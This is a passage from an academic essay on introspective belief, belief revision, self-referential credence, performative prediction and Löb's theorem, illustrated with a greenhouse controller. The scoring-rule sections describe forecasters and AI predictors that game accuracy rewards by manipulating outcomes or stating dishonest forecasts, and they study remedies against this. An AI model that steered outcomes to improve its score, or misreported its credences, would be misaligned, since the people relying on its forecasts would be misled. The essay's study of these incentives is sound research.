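Positive introspection and consistency together exclude peculiar reasoners, by steps 2 and 3 of Hintikka's proof. We need negative introspection to exclude unstable reasoners, and with them belief in belief. Suppose BBp is true and Bp is false. By negative introspection, the agent believes that it does not believe p. But it also believes that it does believe p, so it is inconsistent. In Hintikka's logic we don't need to assume consistency to rule this out, because an inconsistent agent there believes everything, including p, which contradicts the supposition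 that Bp is false.

Negative introspection also makes an agent conceited, meaning that for every p it believes "if I believe p, then p". If the agent believes p, it also believes this conditional, because the conditional follows from p. If it does not believe p, it believes that it doesn't, and the conditional follows from that. So the standard ideal agent can be wrong about the weather, but it believes of each of its beliefs that it is true. Löb's theorem makes this form of self-trust dangerous for agents that can reason about their own proofs. When only certainties count as beliefs, conceit alone prevents belief in belief, because an agent that is certain of both "I believe p" and "if I believe p, then p" is also certain of p.

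Positive introspection and consistency are not enough. The following model has three worlds, and p says that it will rain.

| World | Sees | Is p true? | Does the agent believe p? | Does it believe that it believes p? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | v and u | yes | no | yes |
| v | u | no | yes | yes |
| u | u | yes | yes | yes |

Every world sees at least one world, so the agent is consistent everywhere. Whenever one world sees a second and the second sees a third, the first also sees the third, so positive introspection holds everywhere. At w the agent does not believe that it will rain, because w sees the dry world v. But at both v and u the agent believes that it will rain, so at w the agent believes that it has this belief.

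We can add probabilities to the model. Suppose that at w the agent gives u a probability of 0.8 and v a probability of 0.2. Its credence in rain is then 0.8, but it is certain that its credence in rain is 1. It would close the greenhouse roof only if that cost less than 80 euros, but it predicts that it would do so at any cost below 100 euros.

The agent at w makes this mistake because it allows that it may be wrong. It thinks it may be in v, where it is certain of rain on a day that stays dry. It is usually sensible to think "I believe that it will rain, but I could be mistaken", but if belief means certainty, an agent that leaves open a dry day doesn't believe that it will rain. Negative introspection would repair the model by requiring v and u each to see both v and u. At v and u, the agent would then not believe that it will rain, and at w it would correctly believe that it lacks this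 belief.

### Learning something changes the learner

These axioms describe an agent at a single moment. The standard theory of how beliefs should change is called AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences that contains everything that follows from it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* explains. Let G be this set and G∗p the set after the agent has revised it to include p. Three of the theory's postulates matter here:

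- Success: G∗p contains p.
- Preservation: if G does not contain not-p, then G∗p contains everything in G.
- Consistency: if p is not a contradiction, then G∗p is consistent.

Preservation requires an agent to keep its old beliefs when new information is compatible with them. Bayesian conditioning preserves certainties in the same way, since a statement with probability 1 keeps that probability when the agent conditions on anything it thought possible.

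The postulates work well for beliefs about the world but conflict when the belief set also contains beliefs about itself. *Segerberg on the Paradoxes of Introspective Belief Change* (Enqvist and Olsson 2013) gives the example of someone who has tossed a coin but not yet looked at it. She has no opinion on whether it landed heads, and she correctly believes that she does not believe it did. When she looks and sees heads, Success requires her to believe that the coin landed heads. Nothing she believed ruled out heads, so Preservation requires her to keep her belief that she does not believe it landed heads. Learning an ordinary fact has made her a peculiar reasoner. If she also has positive introspection, her beliefs are now inconsistent, which violates the Consistency postulate.

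In *Belief Change for Introspective Agents*, Lindström and Rabinowicz give the full derivation and credit closely related paradoxes to André Fuhrmann and Isaac Levi in the late 1980s. They conclude that Preservation is at fault, because an agent that learns p must drop "I do not believe p" even though the two are compatible. That sentence was true until learning p made it false. As they put it in *DDL Unlimited*, the agent's own state of belief has become part of the reality it is exploring.

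Negative introspection contributes to the problem. If an agent with negative introspection does not believe something, it believes that it does not believe it. This protects the agent from belief in belief, but that belief about itself becomes false as soon as the agent learns the fact in question. The agent therefore has to revise its self-model with every discovery.

### Updates that cannot be learned as stated

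A problem remains even if we give up Preservation. Suppose that it is going to rain, the controller has no opinion about whether it will, and an operator tells it, "It is going to rain, and you do not believe that it will." The message is true. By Success the controller should now believe the message, but this is Moore's sentence for the controller, and a consistent controller with positive introspection cannot believe it.

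The situation can be modelled with two worlds, one wet and one dry. In each world the controller considers both possible, and so believes in neither rain nor dry weather. The message is true in the wet world and false in the dry one. The usual way to model learning a truth is to delete the worlds where it is false, which here leaves only the wet world. The controller then believes in rain, so the message is now false. Caie calls such sentences self-refuting, because they become false when an agent of this kind learns them. The controller has still learned from the message that it will rain.

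Lindström and Rabinowicz prove that the difficulty affects every agent that is ignorant of anything. They assume Success and three other principles: that revision is always possible, that a consistent agent never believes Moore's sentence, and that learning a truth never makes a consistent agent inconsistent. These assumptions imply that the agent already believes every truth. If it did not believe some truth p, someone could tell it "p, and you do not believe p", and the assumptions would contradict each other.

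Baltag, Fiutek and Smets (2014), in *DDL as an "Internalization" of Dynamic Belief Revision*, hold that Success is the mistake and that Lindström and Rabinowicz were wrong to blame Preservation. They distinguish static revision, which yields an agent's new beliefs about how things were before an update, from dynamic revision, which yields its new beliefs about how things are afterwards. After the operator's message, the controller should believe that the message was true when the operator sent it, but not that it is still true. Success therefore always holds for static revision, but it holds for dynamic revision only if the sentence is not about beliefs.

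The two diagnoses fit different cases. In the coin example, Success rightly requires the agent to believe that the coin landed heads, and she must give up her old belief about herself. The proof about the operator's message never uses Preservation, so giving up Preservation would not help there. An agent that revises its beliefs about itself needs both corrections.

### Dating beliefs

Several repairs depend on separating the state an agent's beliefs are about from the state in which it has them. Lindström and Rabinowicz do this by evaluating each sentence relative to a pair of states. Giacomo Bonanno attaches a time to each belief. In his system, the person who looks at the coin at ten o'clock believes at ten that it landed heads and that she did not believe this at nine. Both beliefs are true, and Preservation can remain because it no longer turns a claim about her beliefs at nine into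 one about her beliefs at ten. Enqvist and Olsson give one-way translations between these two systems and a third by Johan van Benthem, and argue that all three solve the problem in essentially the same way.

Krister Segerberg, who developed the logic in which these paradoxes arose, proposed a different repair, in which an agent that learns p revises by "p, and I believe p". This contradicts its old belief that it does not believe p, so Preservation no longer requires the agent to keep that belief, and the agent drops it. The same problem could reappear one level up, with the belief that it does not believe that it believes p, but Segerberg showed that positive introspection and consistency rule this out. Enqvist and Olsson object that he gives no independent reason for the new definition. Someone can learn that it is raining without thinking about her own beliefs. This is a good objection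 to the proposal as a general account of learning, but an engineer could still build a machine that works as Segerberg describes.

Dating has a limitation that matters for such a machine, because the two-state system of Lindström and Rabinowicz determines what an agent believes about its earlier state after an update, but not what it should believe about its new state. Beliefs about the weather can carry over, since learning something does not change the weather. Most beliefs about beliefs should carry over too. For example, news about the weather in Sweden gives no one a reason to change her mind about whether she believes that the earth is round. But some must change, and Lindström and Rabinowicz say that it is much harder to formulate a general rule for which ones.

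### The stale self-model

A self-model that stores copies of the agent's credences faces this problem in practice. At nine in the morning the controller's credence in rain is 0.3, and a background routine copies the figure into the self-model, where the operator's display and a planning program can read it. At ten a camera shows a bank of dark cloud. It does so on 84 percent of wet days and 9 percent of dry ones, whatever the barometer reads. The controller updates its credence:

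P(rain | cloud) = (0.84 × 0.3) / (0.84 × 0.3 + 0.09 × 0.7) = 0.252 / 0.315 = 0.8

The program that moves the roof uses the new figure immediately, but the copy in the self-model is still 0.3. If closing the roof costs 50 euros, the controller closes it, while the planning program predicts that it will stay open and leaves the fans off. The greenhouse then overheats, although the copy was accurate when the routine made it and the controller's credence in rain is correct.

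Conditioning alone will not correct the copy. If the controller treats the picture as evidence only about the weather, the update doesn't change its credence in "my credence in rain is 0.3". Dating the entry keeps it true, because the controller's credence at nine was 0.3. The date also shows that the figure is an hour old, but the planning program still has no record of the current credence.

The most direct remedy is shared storage, where the self-model keeps no copy of the credence and reads the number that moves the roof. This adds no work when evidence arrives and one lookup whenever something consults the self-model. Both kinds of introspection then hold automatically for the present credence. Caie describes a similar choice in the logic of belief revision. In one common model, an update changes the agent's outlook in every world, so an agent that learns a simple fact also believes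 that it believes the fact, believes that it believes that, and so on without end. If the update changed the agent's outlook only in the actual world, the agent could learn the fact without believing that it had.

Shared storage works only if the acting credence is stored as a number. A controller that calculates its credence afresh for every decision has to repeat the calculation whenever something consults the self-model. In a large network of variables, an exact calculation can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network, which is the usual reason for keeping copies. The self-model must also read the number that the controller acts on. If the roof program adds a safety margin to the stored credence before using it, the stored credence is no longer the acting credence.

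If the designers keep copies, the order of updates matters. The controller should first update its credence in rain, then the self-model's record of that credence, then any beliefs about the self-model, and it should not act or report until it has finished. The opposite order would copy the old figure again. If a piece of evidence changes k credences and the self-model has m levels, the controller must write (m + 1) × k numbers instead of k before it can operate the roof. This procedure is close to Segerberg's proposal, since the controller stores a new belief and the fact that it has that belief in one step.

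Much of that work is wasted if most of the copies are never read. A method that takes less work is to number the updates and mark each copy with the number of the update at which the controller made it. If a copy's number is out of date when the copy is needed, the controller recalculates the copy before it is read. Each update then requires only adding one to a counter, and each reading requires a comparison and sometimes a recalculation. Some of these recalculations are unnecessary, because most evidence leaves most credences unchanged. Avoiding them would require a record of which credences depend on which evidence.

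Fervari and Velázquez-Quesada (2017) take a similar approach in logic. They start with an agent that has no introspection and define explicit operations that give it introspection, so the axioms describe the result of operations the agent has performed. A machine could perform these operations only for the credences that its planner or operators use, leaving its self-model unreliable about the rest.

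Even an up-to-date self-model describes only the present, while a planner often needs to predict what the controller will do later. At nine o'clock the self-model correctly gives the controller's credence in rain as 0.3, but that credence will change by ten. With probability 0.315 the camera will show cloud and the credence will rise to 0.8, and otherwise it will fall to about 0.07. To predict whether the roof will be closed, the planner has to work through both cases.

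## Credences that change the truth of what they are about

The controller's credence can affect whether the seedlings survive, though it can't affect the weather. Suppose a frost is coming, and the controller sets the overnight heating according to its credence c that the seedlings will survive. Their chance of survival is then a function of c, written f(c). A fixed point is a credence for which f(c) = c, so holding that credence makes the chance of survival equal to it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses the same condition to define a correct forecast when the forecast affects the outcome.

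### One fixed point, two, or none

How many fixed points there are depends on how the controller uses its credence. Here are three heating rules it might follow.

| Heating rule | Chance of survival f(c) | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional: heat in proportion to c | 0.1 + 0.8c | 0.5 |
| Triage: heat only if c is above 0.5 | 0.9 if c is above 0.5, otherwise 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.9 |
| Complacent: heat only if c is below 0.5 | 0 if c is at least 0.5, otherwise 1 | none |

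Under the proportional rule, a controller that starts with a credence of 0 can work out that the chance is then 0.1. If it moves its credence to 0.1, the chance becomes 0.18, and at 0.18 it becomes 0.244. Each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance to the fixed point, 0.5, so repeated steps bring the credence arbitrarily close to it. This happens from any starting credence because the slope of f is less than 1.

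The triage rule saves fuel by not heating plants that will probably die anyway. A controller that starts with a credence of 0.3 that a seedling will survive leaves the heating off, calculates a chance of 0.1 and stays there. One that starts at 0.6 turns the heating on and settles at 0.9. Both final credences are self-endorsed and accurate, although nine in ten seedlings die in the first greenhouse and one in ten in the second. If the first controller also concludes that heating would not have helped, it will never record anything that corrects the mistake, a situation economists call a self-confirming equilibrium.

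The complacent rule turns the heating off when the seedlings seem safe. On a night when they are certain to die without heating and to live with it, every credence about their survival is wrong. A controller that keeps recalculating will alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Boeken and colleagues give an almost identical example, in which a forecast of many Covid-19 cases leads policymakers to impose social distancing, which prevents the cases.

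A continuous f always has a fixed point, because its graph starts at or above 0 and ends at or below 1, so it must meet the diagonal. The complacent rule has no fixed point because its f jumps from 1 to 0 at c = 0.5. If the controller instead tossed a fair coin to decide on the heating when its credence was exactly 0.5, 0.5 would be a fixed point.

### Why accuracy does not select the fixed point

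It might seem that rewarding a reasoner for accuracy would lead it to a fixed point. Forecasters are often scored by the squared difference between their credence and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. This is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that when the chance of the event is settled independently of the forecast, a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating that chance. When the chance depends on c, the expected squared error is

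f(c) × (1 − c)² + (1 − f(c)) × c² = (f(c) − c)² + f(c) × (1 − f(c))

The first term on the right measures how far the credence is from the chance, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. Normally a forecaster can reduce only the first term. The controller can reduce the second as well, by making the seedlings' fate more predictable. Under the proportional rule, the sum comes to

0.1 + 0.6c − 0.6c²

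At the fixed point of 0.5, the credence equals the chance of survival, but survival is as unpredictable as a coin toss, so the expected error is 0.25. At a credence of 0, the mismatch between credence and chance adds 0.01 and the unpredictability adds 0.09, for an expected error of 0.1. A credence of 1 does equally well. The fixed point is the worst credence the controller could have by this measure. A reasoner scored on accuracy will therefore state an extreme credence such as 0, even though it can work out that the chance is then 0.1.

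Whether this reasoner deceives itself depends on how the stated number is used. If it is only a report, the reasoner can believe 0.1 and say 0, which is dishonest but involves no false belief. If the heating program uses the same number, the controller acts on a credence that its own calculation contradicts. That credence is not self-endorsed, and the controller holds it only because of how it is scored.

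Chan (2022) showed in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* that strictly proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating events through their forecasts, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) considered an expert who knows how her report will affect the outcome and chooses the report with the best expected score. They proved that for every strictly proper rule and every credence p strictly between 0 and 1, there is a function f from reports to outcome probabilities whose only fixed point is p, but for which a different report has a higher expected score.

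These cases are also typical. If f is drawn at random from a sufficiently smooth distribution, the best report is almost never a fixed point between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no event, such a fixed point can be the best report only if a small change in the report doesn't change the chance, or if a small change in the chance doesn't change an honest forecaster's expected score. With squared error, the second condition holds only at 0.5. The proportional rule has its fixed point at 0.5, but as we saw, that fixed point is the worst report.

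Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a bound on how wrong the best report can be. With squared error and a single yes-or-no event, the best report differs from the resulting chance by at most half the slope of f. The error can still be large. For example, if the slope is 0.5 and the fixed point is 0.49, the best report is 0, which makes the chance 0.245. In their simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated functions, the average distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities was 0.1.

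### Keeping forecasts honest

One remedy is to change the scoring rule. For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that bring the best report as close to a fixed point as desired, if there is a known limit on the slope of f. These rules must penalize some errors enormously more than others. The researchers say it would be unrealistic, for example, to pay a human expert millions of dollars for forecasts near two thirds and a few cents for forecasts near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the best report arbitrarily close to a fixed point for every f with a given limit on its slope.

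Another remedy is to change what the forecaster optimises. If it treats the latest chance as given, fits its next forecast to that chance, and repeats, it can stop only at a fixed point. It never gets credit for making the event easier to predict. Under the proportional rule, this procedure produces the series of steps from 0 towards 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, several forms of machine learning, and prediction markets in which each trader has little influence, also lead to fixed points or close to them.

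Which fixed point the forecaster reaches can depend on where it starts. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run, given a forecast p, is

f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9)

This function has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. A forecaster that keeps refitting will end at 0.1 if it starts below 0.6, and at 0.9 if it starts above. Both forecasts are honest and have the same expected squared error, but a run is nine times as likely under the forecast of 0.9, so honesty alone does not make such a forecaster safe for the bank's customers.

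Boeken and colleagues recommend forecasting the outcome conditional on whatever the forecast influences. The complacent controller has no correct credence that the seedlings will survive, but it can correctly predict that they will survive if heated and die otherwise. These conditional credences don't depend on what the controller does. If we know only which variables influence which, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist only when the variables conditioned on block every path from the forecast to the outcome.

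Ordinary scoring rules can still reward false conditional forecasts. Suppose an adviser knows that a crop will succeed with probability 0.5 if the grower plants one variety and 0.25 if she plants another, and that she will plant whichever has the higher forecast. If the adviser is honest, she plants the better variety and the adviser's expected squared error is 0.25. If the adviser instead forecasts 0.2 for the better variety and 0.25 for the other, she plants the worse one and the adviser's expected squared error falls to about 0.19. Because the better variety is never planted, no outcome can show that its forecast was false. Boeken and colleagues adapt this example from Othman and Sandholm, and prove that in general ordinary scoring rules cannot guarantee correct conditional forecasts.

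The grower could pay the adviser according to how well her own crop does. She could add a bonus for accuracy that is too small to make it worthwhile to steer her towards the worse variety. Or she could penalise only the mismatch and not the unpredictability. Under the proportional heating rule, the mismatch is 0.04 × (0.5 − c)², which is zero only at the fixed point. But to estimate it, she needs at least two outcomes under each action that occurs, because a single outcome doesn't show how much of the error was unavoidable. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes scoring two or more forecasters by their accuracy relative to each other. An action that is easier to predict then helps them all equally, so none gains by steering the decision. In toy experiments, models trained this way did not learn to manipulate outcomes, even where the environment rewarded it.

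### A sentence about its own credence

A sentence can create the same difficulty as the complacent rule without any heating. Let L be the sentence "my credence in this sentence is below 0.5". L is true if the agent's credence in L is below 0.5, and false otherwise. So L has the same function f as the complacent rule, which has no fixed point.

Michael Caie argued in 2013 that no agent can be both coherent and perfectly informed of its credence in such a sentence. Suppose an agent is both. If its credence in L is at least 0.5, it knows this, so it is certain that L is false and its credence in L must be 0. If its credence in L is below 0.5, it knows this, so it is certain that L is true and its credence must be 1. Either way, there is a contradiction. Schechter points out in *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles* that the agent doesn't need to be certain which side of 0.5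 its credence is on, only more confident than not.

A coherent agent must therefore be poorly informed about itself, to a degree we can calculate. Its credence in L is also its credence that its credence in L is below 0.5. If that number is 0.7, the agent gives a probability of 0.7 to a false statement about itself. If it is 0.2, the agent gives a probability of 0.8 to the false statement that its credence is at least 0.5. The best it can do is 0.5, which still gives a probability of 0.5 to a false statement. Shared storage kept the controller's self-model up to date about rain, but it doesn't help here, because when the controller looks up its credence in L and corrects it, the correction makes the new number wrong.

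Caie concluded that the agent should give up coherence. The usual accuracy argument for coherence compares an agent's credences with every way the world could be, but the agent's credence in L rules some of those out. If the agent has a credence of 0.5 in L, then L is false, so the most accurate credence in not-L is 1. The total squared error is then 0.25, whereas the best coherent pair, 0.5 and 0.5, has a total of 0.5. By this standard, the agent's credences in L and not-L should add up to 1.5.

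Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-Referential Probability*, finds that this standard can also require negative credences and different credences in logically equivalent sentences. She suggests rejecting it and having an agent instead ask how accurate its candidate credences are from the perspective of the credences it already has. In response to the argument from sure losses, she suggests that an agent should not bet according to its credences in such cases. Its betting odds on these sentences would then no longer show what it believes, which would weaken the link between credence and action.

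Banning sentences like L would not solve the problem either, because it can also arise from how other people respond to an agent's credences. Campbell-Moore adapts an example from the philosopher Hilary Greaves, in which Alice will get a promotion if and only if her credence that she will get it is below 0.5, because her insecure boss dislikes confidence and she cannot hide hers.

Campbell-Moore therefore develops several ways to interpret a language that contains such sentences. One gives sentences intervals of probability instead of single numbers. An interval from 0 to 1, for example, would leave it open whether the credence is below 0.5, and so whether the sentence is true. However, some axioms of probability no longer hold under this interpretation. Another uses sets of probability functions. Suppose the set contains just the credences 0 and 1. A credence of 0 makes L true, so it is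 replaced by 1, and a credence of 1 makes L false, so it is replaced by 0. The set therefore stays the same, although neither of its members is a fixed point. A third interpretation keeps the probability axioms but revises the credences in an endless sequence, which makes it difficult to identify any stage as the correct one.

Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues that a rational agent should suspend judgement about sentences like L. Bowen treats suspended judgement as a definite attitude and represents it by imprecise credences. The problem can then recur, because a situation can depend on that attitude too. Suppose that the complacent controller turns the heating off only when it has a precise credence of at least 0.5 in survival. If it suspends judgement, the heating stays on and the seedlings live. A controller that understands itself should therefore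 be certain that they will live, but that certainty would make it turn the heating off. Bowen replies that in such cases it can be indeterminate which attitude the agent has. That may be acceptable for an agent in a philosophical example, but it doesn't settle whether an actual controller leaves the heating on or turns it off.

Schechter's own paradox shows that we cannot solve the problem just by making agents less introspective. It concerns the rational credence in a sentence, whether or not any agent has that credence. His sentence S says that the rational credence in S is 0. He assumes only that it is never rational to give any credence to "A, and the rational credence in A is 0". When A is S, both halves are equivalent to S, so the rational credence in S must be 0. But that is what S says, so we have proved S, and a proved sentence should have a rational credence above 0. Schechter discusses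 several ways out, such as restricting the assumption or accepting contradictions, and finds a drawback in each.

### Adopting a belief for its effects

Greaves constructed her cases to test whether a rational agent should adopt whatever credences would make it most accurate overall. In one case, which Konek and Levinstein discuss in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, Emily sees a child playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse and can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, the probability that each of them will come out to play is 1 − 0.5x.

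If Emily believes her eyes and sets x to 1, each of the ten has an even chance of coming out. Her best credence about each is 0.5, and her expected squared error over all eleven propositions is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she manages to be certain that there is no child in front of her, all ten will certainly come out. She can then be right about all ten, and her total squared error is 1, from the child she denies. Minimizing expected squared error therefore seems to require her to deny what she can plainly see.

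Konek and Levinstein reply that this confuses a belief with the act of adopting it. An act is good if it changes the world in the way the agent wants, but a belief is good if it fits the world as it is. They borrow an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. If a shopper has butter on his list but buys margarine, the mistake is in what he bought, whereas if a detective following him writes down butter, the mistake is in her record. Adopting the false belief may be an effective way for Emily to become more accurate. Once she has adopted it, though, she knows that credences that also gave probability 1 to there being a child in front of her would fit the world better. She also knows that moving to those credences would make her less accurate. Konek and Levinstein conclude that her state is irrational even though the act that produced it may not be.

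This is a convincing answer for Emily, because the child is in front of her whatever she thinks. It also counts against the controller that states 0 under the proportional rule, since 0.1 would fit the resulting chance better. But it doesn't determine which of the triage rule's two fixed points to adopt, because each fits the world it produces. In an example from Greaves, Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed. Every credence is then a fixed point, and Bob has an obvious reason to prefer 1.

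### Choosing among fixed points

FixDT, or fixed-point decision theory, lets the agent use that reason. Abram Demski, who has set it out, developed it with Scott Garrabrant and others. The agent doesn't start with a prior probability for each event. It starts with a map b, which takes any set of credences the agent might adopt and returns the probabilities that it thinks would result. An ordinary prior is the special case in which b returns the same probabilities whatever the agent adopts. The agent must then satisfy two requirements:

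- Its credences p must be a fixed point of the map, so that b(p) = p.
- Among the fixed points, it must choose one with the highest expected utility.

Suppose the seedlings are worth 100 euros and a night's heating costs 30. Under the triage rule, a credence of 0.9 has an expected value of 90 − 30 = 60 euros, and a credence of 0.1 has an expected value of 10. A FixDT controller therefore adopts the credence of 0.9, which turns the heating on, and the seedlings probably survive. The theory doesn't need a separate list of actions. If an agent finds that its arm goes up whenever it believes it will, it can raise the arm by adopting that belief. The forum post *On decision-prediction fixed points* similarly suggests that for an agent with a good enough model of itself, predicting its next action amounts to deciding on it.

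This looks like wishful thinking, since the agent believes something because its being true would be good. The first requirement is meant to prevent that, but it is only as reliable as the map. If the heater has broken and the map does not allow for this, the controller will still choose a credence of 0.9 when the true chance is 0.1. The resulting belief is self-endorsed and false, and a controller that valued the seedlings less might have avoided it.

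The complacent rule causes another kind of error. Because the true function has no fixed point, Demski requires b to be continuous and treats this as a limit on the agent's self-knowledge. Suppose the controller's map falls steeply from 1 to 0 as its credence goes from 0.49 to 0.51. The map has a fixed point at 0.5, so the controller can satisfy the theory. But at 0.5 the heating program turns the heating off and the seedlings die, so the credence is badly wrong even though it meets the controller's own standards.

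FixDT agents can also find it hard to learn what they control. Suppose the triage controller's map assigns seedlings a 0.1 chance of survival whatever the controller believes. The map's only fixed point is 0.1, so the controller never turns on the heating and never finds out that heating works. To test a credence of 0.9, it would have to adopt that credence even though it is not a fixed point of the map. A controller that treated heating as an ordinary action could switch it on for one night and see what happened.

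Some fixed points are hard to learn even when the agent suspects they exist. In the bank example, a forecast just above or below 0.6 leads to a chance slightly further from 0.6 in the same direction, so the agent would stay at 0.6 only if it guessed that number exactly. Demski's proposed learning process uses competing hypotheses that gain and lose influence like traders in a market, as in logical inductors. He argues that a hypothesis has no expected gain in influence from supporting an unstable fixed point. One reply is that the agent could infer the fixed point from how nearby credences move away from it, but others doubt that the market would reward this. Limiting the agent to stable fixed points would make learning easier but would rule out some choices it might prefer.

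### Predictions that start a movement

Active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, explains ordinary movement as the result of self-fulfilling predictions. According to the theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and tries to reduce the error, either by changing the prediction or by acting to change the signals. To raise an arm, the brain predicts the signals that muscles and joints would send if the arm were up. This prediction is false at first because the arm is still down, and reflexes reduce the error by raising the arm.

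For this to work, the brain must temporarily give less weight to the evidence that the arm is down. Suppose the greenhouse roof is controlled in the same way. The roof is closed, at 0 degrees, but the controller predicts that it is open at 40 degrees, and a slow motor moves the roof toward the predicted angle. Each new prediction is a weighted average of the old one and the sensor reading. If the sensor has four times the weight of the old prediction, the prediction falls to 8 degrees after one reading and 1.6 after two, so the roof hardly moves. If the weights are reversed, the first reading lowers the prediction only to 32 degrees, so the motor has time to open the roof.

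It is doubtful whether such a prediction is a belief. If it means that the roof will soon be open, it can be an accurate belief of the sort FixDT allows, since the controller has good reason to expect the motor to work. But the prediction that drives the motor has to differ from the current reading, so it is more naturally understood to mean that the roof is open now. In that case it behaves like Anscombe's shopping list, since the controller corrects a mismatch by moving the roof. Konek and Levinstein do not define belief and desire by this difference. They do consider a God whose belief that there is light causes the light, and they hold that the belief has no value as a belief until the light is there.

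The answer is clearer under Ramsey's test. A person about to raise her arm would not bet that it is already up, so the prediction is not her acting credence about her arm's position. It is more like a thermostat's temperature setting, which is a target rather than a belief about how warm the room is now.

The prediction can become a belief if other parts of the system use it as one. Suppose the roof motor jams on a rainy day. If the controller keeps predicting 40 degrees and gives little weight to the sensor, the motor keeps pushing against the jam, which may be harmless. But if the irrigation program uses the same number as the roof's position, it will turn off the water as if rain could reach the seedlings. The system then acts on a false credence, which the sensor does little to correct because the controller gives it little weight in order to move the roof. A designer can avoid this by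 storing the target and the estimated position separately, but the controller would then no longer use a single prediction for both perception and movement.

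## How far an agent can trust its own reasoning

An agent can check its beliefs only by reasoning about them, so it must also decide how far to trust that reasoning. The standard ideal agent in the logic of belief trusts its reasoning completely, in that it believes "if I believe p, then p is true" for every p. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem about formal arithmetic that rules out this attitude for many reasoners, and Raymond Smullyan later restated it in terms of belief.

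### Löb's theorem

The theorem concerns a reasoner that believes all logical truths and everything that follows from its beliefs, has positive introspection, and knows these facts about itself. It can also form sentences that refer to themselves, as arithmetic can by using numbers as codes for sentences. So for any p there is a sentence k that amounts to "if I believe this sentence, then p".

Suppose the reasoner believes Bp → p, where the arrow means "if ..., then". It then comes to believe each of these lines:

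1. k → (Bk → p), because that is what k means.
2. Bk → B(Bk → p), because it believes that it believes line 1, and that it believes whatever follows from its beliefs.
3. Bk → (BBk → Bp), again because it believes that it believes whatever follows from its beliefs.
4. Bk → BBk, because it knows that it has positive introspection.
5. Bk → Bp, from lines 3 and 4.
6. Bk → p, from line 5 and its belief that Bp → p.
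7. k, because line 6 is what k means.
8. Bk, from line 7 by positive introspection.
9. p, from lines 6 and 8.

If p is "it will rain", the reasoner now believes it will rain without having looked at the weather. It needed only to believe that if it came to believe it would rain, it would be right.

A reasoner that trusts itself about every proposition can repeat the proof for every p, including contradictions, so it ends up believing everything. Trusting itself about a single contradiction is enough to cause this. If p is a contradiction, Bp → p means that the reasoner does not believe p, so a reasoner that trusts itself about p believes itself consistent. A reasoner of this kind that believes itself consistent is therefore inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem in terms of belief.

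Hintikka's ideal agents can trust themselves completely and stay consistent because their models need not contain a sentence like k. Suppose an agent always considers both a wet world and a dry world possible, and p is "it will rain". If the agent believed k, then k would be true only in the wet world, so the agent would not believe it. If the agent did not believe k, then k would be true in both worlds, so the agent would believe it. No set of worlds fits k, so the proof, which needs k, cannot be carried out. An agent loses this protection once it knows enough arithmetic to reason about its own program.

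### Approving a successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out in 2013 what this means for an agent that builds or approves other agents. Suppose the greenhouse controller may open the roof only after proving that the seedlings will survive. Engineers offer to replace it with a faster controller with the same axioms and the same rule. Before approving the replacement, the old controller has to prove that whenever the new one proves an opening safe, the opening is safe. Since both use the same axioms, the old controller has to prove "if my axioms prove that this opening is safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for openings it can already prove safe. *Tiling agents* calls this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

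The old controller could work through every opening in advance, but then it would gain little from a faster successor. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) discuss what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean principle, that an agent must be able to trust a successor whose decisions it cannot predict. The old controller could also approve a successor with weaker axioms, if its own axioms can prove that the weaker ones lead only to true conclusions. But that successor would have to choose a still weaker one, and so on.

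Stuart Armstrong pointed out that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. If belief means a credence of at least 0.9, for example, an agent can believe two premises and have a credence of only 0.8 in what follows from them. Löb's proof combines beliefs repeatedly, so it fails for such an agent. This removes a reason for distrust, but it doesn't show that the agent will trust its successor.

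Demski and colleagues offer some initial positive results. They consider agents that use updateless decision theory, under which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before seeing its evidence. If such an agent chooses all its future actions in a single calculation, and its results depend only on its outward behaviour, it never strictly prefers to modify itself. This is because any plan that includes a self-modification is only as good as a plan with the same outward behaviour and no modification. The researchers find this unsatisfying because a single calculation makes all the decisions, so no part of the agent has to trust another.

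An agent that chooses one action at a time does have to trust itself, and this can go wrong. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased before the second. It gets 10 dollars for pressing green both times, 5 dollars for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the other press is red with probability q, and that its present choice doesn't affect this, the expected payoff is 5q dollars for red and 10(1 − q) dollars for green. It therefore prefers red whenever q is above two thirds, although it would earn more by committing itself to press green both times. The researchers can prove that such an agent doesn't want to modify itself, but only by assuming that problems like this do not arise. They call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" and look for weaker ones.

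### Probabilities that describe themselves

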